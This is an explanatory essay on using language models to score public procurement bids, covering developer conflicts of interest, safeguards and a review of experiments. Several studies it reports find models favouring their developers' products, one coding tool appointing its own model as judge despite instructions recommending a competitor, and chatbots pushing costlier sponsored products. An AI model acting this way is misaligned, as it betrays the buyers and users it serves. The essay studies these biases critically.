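# Should governments build their own language models to judge public contracts? Conflicts of interest, cost, capability and who should build them

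## How a model that scores bids can have a stake in the result

Public procurement is how governments buy goods, services and building works from outside suppliers. It amounts to about 13 percent of GDP in OECD countries, according to the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*. Because the money is public, most legal systems require officials to hold a competition, or tender, for larger purchases and to choose the winner by criteria published in advance. Officials have recently begun to use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for parts of this work.

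The companies that make the strongest language models also sell to governments. A company may therefore have a conflict of interest when it supplies the model used to score bids, because it could gain or lose from the result. One proposed remedy is for the public sector to build or commission its own model. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how a company's interest could influence who wins a contract.

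### From specification to appeal

A tender starts with a specification, a document describing what officials want to buy, which conditions every supplier must meet and how bids will be scored. Suppliers respond with bids that can run to hundreds of pages. Officials then do a pass-or-fail compliance check, which covers whether the forms are complete, the certificates are valid and the company is solvent. If a bid passes, a panel marks the quality of each answer against a guide, which might give five points for a convincing plan with evidence and two for a vague one.

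Price needs no such judgement. In one common method the cheapest bid gets all the price points and the others get a share in proportion:

price points = maximum price points × lowest price ÷ price of this bid

Officials add the quality and price points, and the bid with the highest total wins. They tell the losing bidders the result, then wait before signing the contract, for at least ten days in the European Union. A bidder who thinks the scoring was wrong can complain to a review body or a court, and in some countries, such as Brazil, also to the public auditors.

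Many purchases follow a shorter process called a framework agreement. Officials first appoint one or more suppliers, generally for up to four years, and public bodies then buy from them on terms already set, as Microsoft's *Public Sector AI Procurement Toolkit* (2024) explains. A scoring error in the competition to appoint suppliers can therefore affect purchases for years.

Language models can help at all of these stages except the price formula, which a spreadsheet handles. The quality score needs the most care because two honest panels can differ on it by several points, and nobody can show which was right.

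### What a model is, and who can change it

A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly calculating what is likely to come next and adding a token, a unit of roughly three quarters of an English word. A bid of 60,000 words is therefore about 80,000 tokens. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer (the organisation that trained it) sets during training. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, computers adjust the weights over trillions of words until the model predicts text well. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants, including how it describes itself and its developer.

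Whoever holds a model's weights can run the model and change it. For the strongest commercial models, that is the developer and sometimes a cloud company that hosts them. Customers use these models through an API, sending text to the provider's computers, receiving text back and paying by volume. To score a bid, a ministry's software would send the marking guide, the text of the bid and a request for a mark with reasons. These would follow a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that often tells the model who made it. The ministry or its contractor can write the system prompt, but neither takes part in training the model.

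When a model that scores bids has a stake in the result, the stake belongs to its developer, because the model itself owns nothing and gains nothing from a contract.

### Where governments use models now

Most governments that use AI in procurement do not let it score anything. *AI in public procurement*, a July 2026 survey by the non-profit Open Contracting Partnership, lists 37 public uses, and nearly all of them draft documents, extract data, answer questions or look for signs of fraud. Estonia's procurement chatbot resolves 83 percent of routine queries, and its designers deliberately excluded automated decisions. Brazil's monitoring tool, Alice, checked nearly 191,000 purchases in 2023 and sends alerts to auditors. Only one entry plainly describes scoring. South Africa's National Treasury has algorithms that rate suppliers on competence and on criteria for black economic empowerment.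 The survey does not identify those algorithms as language models or name their developer.

Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts, which audits federal spending, has tried using a language model to help assess complaints that federal funds were misused, many of which concern tenders. *INACIA* (Pereira, Assumpcao and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which has the same name. It extracts the allegations from a complaint, checks whether the court should hear the case, searches statutes and past rulings for material relevant to each allegation, and drafts a recommendation. The system used OpenAI's GPT-4 and ran on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, where the user could switch to any other language model Microsoft offered.

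An auditor needed about 30 hours, at a cost of some $1,750, to prepare a case for the judges, while INACIA, a proof of concept in 2024, needed under 20 minutes and about $10. INACIA only assists the auditor, who decides whether to accept each recommendation. Fixed rules in the software produce the suggested answer on whether the court must act urgently to stop a contract. The model establishes from the documents whether a contract is already in force or something has delayed it.

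Albania's Diella is better known but does less. Prime Minister Edi Rama made this AI system a "minister" in September 2025 and promised that public procurement would be "100 percent free of corruption", as quoted by the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault. According to the online magazine DESIblitz, Diella was meant to help officials draft terms of reference, set eligibility criteria, fix price ceilings and verify bidders' documents, with a human expert signing off each time. The magazine did not list scoring bids among Diella's tasks. The German broadcaster DW found no evidence that Diella had a true decision-making role.

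In November 2025 the Albanian government had still not confirmed which model Diella used, and experts Euronews (2025) consulted thought it was most likely OpenAI's, on Azure. DESIblitz reports that Albania's National Agency for Information Society developed Diella with Microsoft by fine-tuning (training further) a version of OpenAI's GPT. GovInsider's *Using bits and bytes to fight corruption* also says Diella is based on Azure OpenAI.

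The Albanian government now plans to use AI in evaluating bids. In September 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, set a target of autumn 2027 for bringing AI into procurement, according to the Albanian Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. Two months later Rama announced that work on a new electronic procurement system was ready to start. According to the agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Diella would oversee the specifications, the price ceilings and the examination and evaluation of bids, while people would still make the decisions.

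China may start using AI to judge bids sooner. Yicai Global's *China Vows to Use AI in Public Bidding* reports that a February 2026 policy requires selected provinces and cities to use AI within the year to inspect tender documents, help with evaluations and identify bid-rigging. The policy extends this requirement nationwide by the end of 2027. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* reports that the tools are also meant to supervise review committees' decisions and generate recommendations.

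Based on the evidence here, language models help with public tenders, but most of those meant to score bids are still only planned, so governments have time to decide whose models to use for scoring.

### Four bids and one scoring model

Suppose a ministry wants to buy an assistant that drafts replies to citizens' letters. It scores each bid out of 100, with 60 points for quality and 40 for price, and uses a commercial model, through an API, to propose the quality marks. Four companies bid. Bid A comes from the developer of the scoring model. Bid B comes from a software company that would send every letter to a model from the same developer and pay by the token. Bid C comes from a rival developer. Bid D comes from a local firm that runs an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, on its own machines.

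| Bid | Price (€ million) | Quality (of 60) | Price points (of 40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the scoring model's developer | 10.0 | 48 | 32.0 | 80.0 |
| B: a product built on the developer's model | 9.0 | 44 | 35.6 | 79.6 |
| C: a rival developer | 9.5 | 49 | 33.7 | 82.7 |
| D: a local firm with an open-weight model | 8.0 | 38 | 40.0 | 78.0 |

Suppose a perfectly fair panel would give these quality marks. C wins by 2.7 points. Three extra points for A would win it the contract, by 83.0 to 82.7. Taking three points off C would also make A the winner, by 80.0 to 79.7. Careful human markers can easily differ by three points out of sixty, so an official looking only at this tender would have no reason to suspect anything.

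The ministry has a conflict of interest as soon as bid A arrives, whatever marks the model gives. Developer bias is a model's tendency to rate its developer, or products built on its developer's models, above equal alternatives, and only tests of the model can establish it. Either can occur without the other. A developer with ten million euros at stake may have built a model that marks its bids fairly. The OECD warns that skewed training data can make a system favour certain bidders. This can happen without anyone intending it.

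The conflict does damage even though it proves nothing about the marks. C's lawyers will find it quickly, and the ministry will then have to defend a three-point judgement that came from a product made by C's competitor.

### The routes from interest to award

Bid A shows the simplest route, in which the model's developer is also a bidder. Even if nobody orders the model to cheat, post-training that teaches it to speak well of its developer to ordinary customers might also lead it to give the developer's bid higher marks. Albania could end up close to this position. In 2023, according to the EUISS, the EU's institute for security studies, the agency that later built Diella opened a €2.6 million tender for AI to help bring EU law into Albanian law, and Rama struck a deal with OpenAI to use ChatGPT for the work. If Diella one day helps to evaluate a similar tender, a version of OpenAI's model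 will be marking bids for work that OpenAI is an obvious candidate to do.

The developer's interest in bid B is indirect, because the software house's product runs on the developer's model. If the software house spends a fifth of its revenue on API fees, €1.8 million of its €9 million goes to the developer. The ministry may not know this unless the specification requires bidders to name their models. Bid B may also include sample letters that the developer's model wrote, which could raise the bid's score if models show self-preference, a tendency to rate their own text above equally good text from others.

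Shares and partnerships can tie a developer to a bid that has no visible connection with its technology. For example, the developer might own a tenth of the local firm behind bid D. Such ties are common among large companies. Microsoft is a long-standing investor in OpenAI and hosts its models, but also sells models of its own. A customer quoted on a Microsoft marketing page says a custom version of Microsoft's Code 2 Flash outperforms OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on one kind of network analysis at a fiftieth of the cost. A ministry that uses an OpenAI model through Azure is therefore dealing with two companies that are both partners and rivals. Ownership is probably a weak source of bias, since it can affect the marks a model gives only if the training text or instructions contain some trace of it, but it is a much stronger ground for complaint.

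A model can influence a contract before anyone bids, by helping to write the specification. The Open Contracting Partnership's survey lists a pilot in Tempe, Arizona, of a program that generates scope descriptions, evaluation criteria and qualification questions. Pennsylvania used ChatGPT to consolidate 93 policies for suppliers on state IT contracts into 34. OpenAI's product therefore helped to rewrite the rules for a market in which OpenAI sells, although the consolidation was useful and the survey reports no slant in the result.

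In the ministry's tender, one line in the specification requiring three years' experience with a million users could disqualify bid D at the compliance check, and fair scoring afterwards would not bring it back. Sanchez-Graells (2024) argues in *Public Procurement, Digitalisation, and the Values Challenges* that this risk is general, because technology companies tend to have more digital skill and economic power than the public buyer and so can influence or even set the requirements, the methods and the oversight. Suppliers can do this without a model. Microsoft, for example, sells AI and also has a toolkit on how public bodies should buy it.

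To score bid C through the API, the ministry also has to send C's price, staffing plan and technical design to computers that C's competitor runs. Contracts can forbid the provider to use this material, and a provider that broke this term would risk all its government business. But C cannot check whether the provider complies, so it may write a vaguer bid or not bid at all, which harms competition even if nothing leaks. Using a separate cloud host helps only if the host has no interest in the result. INACIA used a Microsoft service to extract text from scans that ordinary software could not read, and its files could include invoices and full procurement contracts. It would have handled a complaint about a contract that Microsoft had won in the same way.

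A developer can also change the model between tenders. The ministry may test it in March, find it fair, and score bids in September with a different version. New post-training can unintentionally shift the marks, and a customer on the API sees only the output. A review body that wants to repeat the scoring on appeal needs the same weights, but nobody outside the company can run a version the provider has retired.

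### Raising the price, or stopping the service

Scoring costs so little that even a tenfold price rise would be only an annoyance. The Brazilian court had about 2,000 cases a year of the kind INACIA handles. By Pereira and colleagues' figures, the system would cost some $20,000 a year, against $3.5 million for the auditors' work. The developer's leverage comes from the government's other uses of its models. If officials also rely on those models to draft letters, answer tax questions and write code, they have a reason not to offend the developer, and they may go easy on bid A whatever marks the model proposes.

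Withdrawal is the more serious threat, and fear of it was an issue in a 2026 court case. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, barred the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses, and it refused. The government, rather than Anthropic, then ended the relationship. President Trump directed government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth gave the company six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that military and national security platforms already relied widely on Claude.

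The department nonetheless gave the possibility of the reverse as one of its reasons. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation, and Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch".

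On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". It held that Anthropic's motives did not matter under the statute.

It is unclear how far the department believed in the danger. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, had struck down a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company, which was hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports. On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing of the appeal, and the case was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States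 Department of War*. The dissenting appeals judge, Karen Henderson, also saw pressure from the government on vendors, since any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The dispute was over terms of use and no tender depended on it, so it is poor evidence that developers use withdrawal to win contracts. It is better evidence of dependence, because even a very powerful customer allowed itself six months to leave its supplier. A ministry's lawyers can also cite the case, because a US appeals court has accepted that a supplier's continuing ability to change its model can be a security risk even when the supplier means well.

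### When the ministry is buying AI

If the ministry were buying road salt, most of these routes would not apply, because the developer would not be bidding and would hardly care who won. But all four bids in the example are AI products, and the developer has an interest in each. It wants A to win and would settle for B. It competes with C for customers, and each success for D shows other ministries that they can manage without the developer's API.

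Officials also grade more than the text of the bids. To compare AI products, they run each one on test questions and mark the answers. With thousands of answers to mark, they will be tempted to use a model. If they use the developer's model, it will mark its own output in A and B and competitors' output in C and D.

INACIA's evaluation shows how easily this can happen. GPT-4 did much of the system's work, and it also extracted the reference answers from 122 closed cases, turned the human auditors' recommendations into checklists, and marked which items INACIA's drafts contained. The team had reasons to trust this method. A senior researcher checked 30 of the cases and found no extraction errors, and Pereira and colleagues report that the method correlates highly with human judgement. Nobody lost by the arrangement because no rival product was competing, but a company in C's position would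 have had every right to object.

Companies that grade language models have the same problem. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) discussed Scale AI, which ranks language models and also has their developers as customers, including OpenAI and Cohere. They argued that a firm that sells a client training data and then tests the client's model has an incentive to choose tests that suit the model. Even if everyone acts in good faith, the results could be biased, for instance if the same people write the training answers and judge the results. They wanted such firms to disclose their financial interests publicly. They documented a conflict of interest at Scale but noted that they did not see this bias in its rankings at the time.

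Hiring a different company's model would not remove the conflict of interest. If the ministry turned to C's developer, C would be the bidder supplying the model that scores the bids. A developer that had no part in the tender would still compete with A and C elsewhere, and would probably want the next contract.

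## Do models favour the companies that made them?

Some models favour the companies that made them in some settings. Experiments have found strong favouritism, no favouritism and, in a few cases, lower marks for the developer's own products. Researchers usually give a model texts that are identical except for a company's name, ask it many times for a mark or a choice, and compare the answers, so any consistent difference must come from the name.

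If an OpenAI model prefers OpenAI's product to an identical one from a smaller company, that does not by itself establish developer bias. The model's training text may contain more praise of OpenAI, in which case a model from Google would probably show the same preference. Researchers can check for this by putting the same questions to models from other companies, or by changing what the system prompt tells the model about its maker.

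### One line in the system prompt

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries on eight models. In the simplest experiment, a model received sixteen words, half of them pleasant ("love", "success") and half unpleasant ("war", "failure"), and had to write either its own name or a rival's after each. The score was the percentage of words for which the model put its own name after a pleasant word or the rival's after an unpleasant one, so 50 percent means no preference. When tested on the companies' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 87 and 98 percent.

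The team then repeated the test on GPT-4o through the API, and the preference vanished. GPT-4o scored 51 percent against Claude and 53 percent against Gemini. The likely reason was the system prompt. On the ChatGPT website, the prompt apparently begins with a statement that the model is ChatGPT, trained by OpenAI, but the API does not supply this line. Without it, GPT-4o did not reliably identify itself, and when the researchers asked which version of Claude it was, it answered Claude 2.0. When they added the line themselves, the scores rose to 91 percent against Claude and 94 percent against Gemini. When they told GPT-4o that it was one of those rivals, it gave almost every pleasant word to that rival and scored below 1 percent.

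Company names produced the same pattern. GPT-4o matched words in favour of OpenAI over Google 98 percent of the time under the name ChatGPT, but 10 percent of the time under the name Gemini. Even models given the invented identity Kingo preferred Ramp AI, the fictitious company that had supposedly trained them.

If this carries over to scoring, it matters who writes the system prompt. A ministry that calls the API directly can leave out any mention of the developer. A software company that sells a finished scoring tool might tell the model that it is the company's own assistant, which could unintentionally bias the scores towards the company's bids.

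However, a model's word associations may not predict how it would mark bids. Lehr and colleagues point out that GPT-4o also links men with male-dominated jobs, yet does not systematically favour men when it selects people for them. They therefore tested decisions as well.

### From ratings to tender points

The researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for advice on hiring a job candidate who praised one AI model and disparaged another, on buying a security program, and on adopting a medical chatbot in a hospital. Each product proposal had two versions. For example, one version explained that the product ran on GPT because GPT was vastly superior to Claude, and the other swapped the names. The system prompt gave the model either its true identity or the rival's. The models answered on seven-point scales, 240 times for each combination and 11,520 times in all.

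The models rated the options rather than choosing between them. A randomly drawn rating of the option that matched the assigned identity had roughly a 65.6 percent chance of being higher than a rating of the other option, where 50 percent would mean no preference. An instruction to be neutral and unbiased hardly helped. When the researchers added it to six of the twelve variants, the figure was 64.9 percent.

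These averages combine two models and mix true identities with false ones, so they are a poor guide to what a ministry would see. With true identities only, the two models behave quite differently. The ministry in the earlier example gave quality 60 points out of 100, and a scale from 1 to 7 has a range of six, so a gap between two ratings converts like this:

tender points = rating gap ÷ 6 × 60

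Under its true identity, GPT-4o gave the security program an average rating of 5.707 when the program ran on GPT and 5.552 when it ran on Claude. The gap of 0.155 is about 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, or 1.55 points of the total score. The table converts all the product ratings from Lehr and colleagues in the same way. A minus sign means the rival's version got the higher rating.

| Model giving the ratings | Product | Rival | Rating gap | Tender points |
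|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Security program | Gemini | 0.120 | 1.20 |
| GPT-4o | Security program | Claude | 0.155 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4o | Medical chatbot | Gemini | 0.152 | 1.52 |
| GPT-4o | Medical chatbot | Claude | 0.247 | 2.47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Security program | GPT | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Security program | Claude | −0.007 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Medical chatbot | GPT | −0.055 | −0.55 |
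| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Medical chatbot | Claude | −0.137 | −1.37 |

In the ministry's tender, an extra 1.55 points would raise bid A from 80.0 to 81.55, still behind C at 82.7. Even GPT-4o's largest gap is slightly smaller than C's 2.7-point lead. If C had led by only 1.5 points, the extra 1.55 would have made A the winner. Gemini 2.0 Flash would not have helped Google, and in the comparison with Claude on the medical chatbot, Google would have lost more than a point.

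The calculation assumes the same gap on every quality question. In a real bid, the name of the underlying model might affect only the marks for technical answers, which would shrink the total. But the models used only a narrow part of the scale, and a marking guide that spreads marks more widely could enlarge the gap. Marking each bid several times would not help, because averaging does not remove a consistent bias as it does random error.

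The name assigned to the model affected its ratings more than its real name did. When the system prompt told GPT-4o that it was Claude, GPT-4o rated the Claude version of the security program 0.150 higher. Changing that one line moved the comparison by about three tender points, which is more than C's lead.

Lehr owns part of Cangrade, a company that works on removing bias from machine-learning models, though Cangrade did not fund the work and does not build language models. A more important limit is that the models in these rating tests always had an identity, true or false, so the results don't show whether GPT-4o would mark fairly without one.

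### Picking one of four identical bids

Pinkowish (2026), in *LLMs Play Favorites*, did test models without an identity, on a task much closer to procurement. Each model acted as a procurement assistant for an imaginary company buying access to a language model. It had to recommend exactly one of four vendors: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or the Chinese developer Z.ai. All four proposals contained the same prices, speeds and test results. Pinkowish swapped only the names and rotated the order. The assistants were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and open-weight gpt-oss-120b, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

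Further variants told the model which company had made it, usually falsely, or gave the vendors different strengths, such as a faster service at a higher price. In another, one vendor admitted in its statement that it kept customers' data indefinitely and might share it. The experiment took more than 5,000 runs. Naming a creator changed the recommendations, as one would expect from the work on identity. But both OpenAI models strongly favoured OpenAI even when the proposals were identical and nothing told the models which company had made them.

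This seems to conflict with the word-matching test, in which GPT-4o had no preference once the identity line was removed. The difference may come from the models, since GPT-4o could mistake itself for Claude, while newer models may have learned in post-training who made them. The tasks also differ. When a model must pick one of four identical proposals, a slight preference can decide every run, but the same preference might add only a fraction of a point to a mark out of sixty.

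OpenAI's fame may also explain why the two models favour it. Pinkowish describes the result as self-preference, and this reading is supported by the fact that OpenAI's own models stood out, but comparing identical proposals cannot by itself show whether the cause is reputation or developer bias. The distinction would matter little to C's lawyers. The ministry cannot guarantee fair treatment by leaving the developer's name out of the system prompt. Running the model on government computers does not guarantee it either, because gpt-oss-120b's preference is in its weights.

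The order of the proposals also made a large difference. Without position bias, each place would win about 25 percent of the time. These are the percentages Pinkowish found:

| Model | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.2 | 15.1 | 14.7 | 37.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31.9 | 24.8 | 20.5 | 22.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 35.3 | 15.9 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 28.1 | 12.2 | 19.5 | 40.2 |

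GPT-5.4 mini picked the last proposal more than three times as often as the second. This position bias doesn't favour any particular vendor if the order is random. But if a ministry listed these four vendors alphabetically, Anthropic would come first and Z.ai last in every tender, and most of these models would give both an advantage.

A smaller experiment, *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs*, also suggests that gpt-oss-120b favours its maker, OpenAI, but that a Chinese model does not favour its own. Three open-weight models reviewed 63 pairs of short programs, one clean and one with a bug, and decided whether to accept each program or test it first. The experiment varied only the name of the AI system said to have submitted the code. gpt-oss-120b became more cautious whenever it saw a name, but least so for OpenAI's names. With instructions in English, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B accepted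 code most readily under Anthropic's names and least readily under those of its own family. With instructions in Polish, the gap between Qwen's own family and the others nearly disappeared, so a ministry that works in another language cannot assume that English results apply.

Names can bias judgements of ordinary texts as well. The University of Zurich's *LLM judgement* describes an experiment in which Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale had four models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, assess statements on 24 controversial topics. Across 192,000 assessments, the models were biased only when they had information about the source. This suggests that officials could reduce bias in some tenders by removing the bidder's name. That would help less when the ministry is buying AI, because a bidder can hardly describe its product without naming the model it runs on.

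### When nobody asked for a comparison

A model can also steer business to its developer while doing a job that does not look like an evaluation, such as writing software. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, built a test for this called VIBench. It has 20 programming tasks that need an outside service, such as file storage or speech recognition, and several companies sell a comparable version of each. Ten of the models came from Google, Amazon, IBM, Alibaba and OpenAI, which the researchers grouped with Microsoft because of the two companies' partnership. Three more, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, served as controls because their developers had no known tie to any of the services. The measure of bias is a difference in percentage points:

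bias = developer's share of the services its own model chooses − developer's share of the services the controls choose

If a Google model used Google's services in half of its programs and the controls did so in 30 percent of theirs, the bias would be 20 percentage points. Subtracting the controls' share removes most of the preference any model might have for a popular service.

When the models wrote code in a single reply, six of the ten showed a statistically significant bias towards their own company's services. The largest biases were 18.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12.2 for Amazon's Nova Pro and 7.9 for GPT-5.4 mini. The researchers then had seven of the ten work as agents, using tools to build a ten-file project in steps. The biases of the same three models rose to 39.2, 30.8 and 18.2 points. Showing the models a list of the alternatives did not reliably reduce the bias.

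Models also tended to stay with their early choices. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, about 90 percent of the services in later files for unrelated jobs were also Google's. In matched comparisons, four of five affiliated models were more likely than the control models to stay with their early choice, by 30 to 47 points.

Catal and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence of intent, and that the competing services differ in popularity and maturity. The experiment also concerns code rather than tenders, but it helps illustrate the risk in specifications. If a model that helps design a ministry's new system assumes one company's storage service at the start, the rest of the design may come to depend on that company before anyone has invited bids.

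*The Quiet Bundling*, from the newsletter Free Systems, found a sharp difference between how models mark work and how they choose suppliers. It tested two coding tools, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3. In the marking test, each tool graded 25 pieces of code labelled as written by Claude, Codex or a human programmer, or with no author named. Neither tool gave meaningfully better grades to code labelled as its own company's, and both slightly preferred code labelled as human.

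Yet when the tools had to write software that calls an AI model, Claude Code chose Anthropic's API more than 80 percent of the time and Codex chose OpenAI's essentially always. When the tools were free to appoint AI judges in 30 scenarios, including contract arbitration and election certification, both almost always appointed their own model. When the instructions recommended a competitor, Codex generally complied, but Claude Opus 4.6 still appointed itself 92 percent of the time. Through the API, without the coding tool, the same model appointed itself only 7 percent of the time, well below the 25 percent expected from a random pick among the four candidates.

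The difference must come from what the coding tool adds to the model, including a system prompt and a set of ready-made instructions, one of them about Anthropic's own API. Claude's written reasoning cited those instructions in the test on choosing an API but did not mention them by name in the test on appointing judges, so the exact cause there is less certain. Either way, tests of the bare model may badly mislead a ministry that buys a finished scoring product.

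A model may also recommend its developer because the developer's products really are better. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (Dubash and Friedler, 2026) accounts for this by comparing models' rankings with results on standard tests. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ranked the companies for tasks such as coding and mathematics. On average, they placed their own companies' products 0.2 positions higher than the test results justified, which is equivalent to one place in every five rankings. OpenAI's models showed the largest bias. The average bias is small, but a gain of one place would be enough for the runner-up to win a tender.

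All of these biases may be accidental, but companies are also starting to earn money from their chatbots through advertising, which creates a deliberate conflict of interest. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when the company's revenue conflicts with the user's welfare, and most favoured the company in many situations. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, recommended a sponsored product 83 percent of the time, even though it cost almost twice as much as the alternative. There is no sign of sponsorship in tools for scoring bids, but the result makes it hard to argue that a model would protect the ministry's interest if its operator had set it up to serve another.

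### When the bidder writes with the judge's model

Self-preference is a separate problem because it does not depend on whose product a bidder is selling. Any of the four bidders, including the local firm behind bid D, could use the scoring model to write its bid. If the model rated its own prose more highly, bidders would soon learn to buy access to it, and its developer would profit without bidding.

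Hiring offers a close parallel, since applicants use language models to polish their résumés and employers use them to screen the results. In a large controlled experiment, Xu, Li and Jiang (*AI Self Preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, 2025) found that models consistently preferred résumés they had generated to those written by humans or other models, even when the content was of equal quality. The bias against human-written résumés was especially strong, at 68 to 88 percent across the major commercial and open models, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025).

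A model that prefers its own text to human writing may favour model-written text in general, rather than its own in particular. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, separated these two preferences by reanalysing an experiment by Laurito and colleagues, in which five models described products, scientific papers and films. The same models then chose between each of these descriptions and one written by a person. All five tended to choose the model's version. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 percent of the time, while human judges chose them only 36 percent of the time.

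To find out whether a model added something extra for its own text, Żatuchin split each result into parts:

share of wins = overall average + appeal of the writer's text + judge's taste for model-written text + own-model premium

The premium applies only when a model judges its own writing. Model-written product descriptions won 78.8 percent of the time in those cases and 77.5 percent in the others, a premium of 1.3 points. The premium was minus 1.0 points for papers and 5.4 for films. Across all 21,828 valid choices it was 1.9 points, a difference that chance could easily produce. A five-point premium would very probably have shown up in the data, but a three-point premium remains possible.

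Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the answer affects that business. If models all favour the same kind of text, a client needs only one version. This interest is a reason to check the analysis rather than dismiss it, and anyone can recompute the figures from the public data. A more serious weakness is that none of the models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen2.5) is recent.

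Żatuchin also reviews other research, with equally mixed results. Yang and colleagues gave 20 models pairs of texts of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own text while nine marked it down. Awuni and colleagues never let a model judge its own text, but found that models still gave texts by other models in their own family 3.4 to 8.4 points more. This matters for a ministry because a bidder is quite likely to use a cheaper or newer model from the same family as the one that does the scoring.

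Both the hiring study and the reanalysis found that models prefer model-written text to human writing. Their results differ on whether a model prefers its own text to another model's, possibly because they covered different models and kinds of text. On present evidence, a bidder that writes without any model is probably at a greater disadvantage than one that uses a rival to the scoring model. That would be unfair to small firms that write their own bids, but it would not especially help the scoring model's developer.

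Self-preference is harder to identify when the model marks test answers from AI products such as A and B, because a preference for those answers may be deserved. Chen, Wei and colleagues, whose work Żatuchin also reviews, found that strong models preferred their own answers on checkable questions mostly because those answers were right. Without an answer key, the ministry could not tell whether the model's preference was deserved.

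Officials might also ask a model to write the test questions, which could favour models from the same developer. To check for this, Chen and Liu (2026) tested six models in *SemVerBench* on 240 questions about software versions. Claude, GPT and Gemini models each wrote 60 of the questions, and the rest came from official test suites. No model did significantly better on questions written by its own developer's model. GPT-4.1 had the largest advantage, at ten percentage points, and Gemini did worse on its own questions than on the others. Ten points is only six questions out of 60, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage.

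### Other models, other results

Developers have already replaced several of the models in these experiments. OpenAI and Google, for example, have released newer models than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which produced the ratings used in the score calculation. More capable models may be fairer judges, but the evidence here doesn't show that they are. *The Quiet Bundling* reports repeating its experiments with the most recent models at the time, and both OpenAI models that favoured OpenAI in Pinkowish's test were newer than GPT-4o.

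Bias varies between models from the same company, and within one model depending on how it is used. In VIBench, when models wrote code in a single reply, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the strongest bias towards Google's services. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro chose them less often than the controls did in that setting, but favoured them by 16.3 points when it worked as an agent. None of these experiments had a model mark complete bids against a published guide. To find out whether its scoring model is fair, a ministry would have to test that exact version with its own system prompt and on its own kind of tender.

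## Safeguards that keep commercial models in use

A ministry can keep using a commercial model and still limit how much the developer's interest affects the result. It can apply the rules governments already have for consultants who help choose suppliers, and it can arrange the scoring so that a biased model has less influence. Both cost far less than building a new model.

### Hired evaluators and rented models

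US federal law comes closest to describing the problem. Lawyers divide companies' conflicts of interest into three types: biased ground rules, impaired objectivity and unequal access to information. Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* explains that these categories developed through case law on the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing.

Biased ground rules arise when a company helps write the requirements for a contract it may later want. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.5* (2026), a contractor that prepares complete specifications for existing products generally cannot supply those products for a reasonable period. In one official example, a company that writes the specifications for a data system should be excluded from the first hardware purchase that follows. If officials draft a specification with a chatbot, however,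 they are the authors, and the chatbot's developer would probably not count as having prepared it.

Impaired objectivity is the category that matters most for scoring. The regulation forbids agencies to hire a contractor to evaluate its own offers, or a competitor's, "without proper safeguards to ensure objectivity". If a US agency ran the tender in the example and hired A's developer as a consultant to mark the bids, this rule would plainly apply. It is less clear whether the rule covers an API subscription. Officials write the prompt, run the software and sign the marks, so the developer can argue that it supplied a tool and did not evaluate the bids. An agency head can also waive the rule in writing.

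C's worry about sending its price and design to a competitor falls under unequal access to information. A contractor that sees other companies' proprietary information while advising the government must sign agreements with those companies to protect it and use it only for that work. C would then have a promise directly from A's developer, which is better than relying on the ministry's contract. But the duty applies to "advisory and assistance services", and renting a model through an API does not fit that description well.

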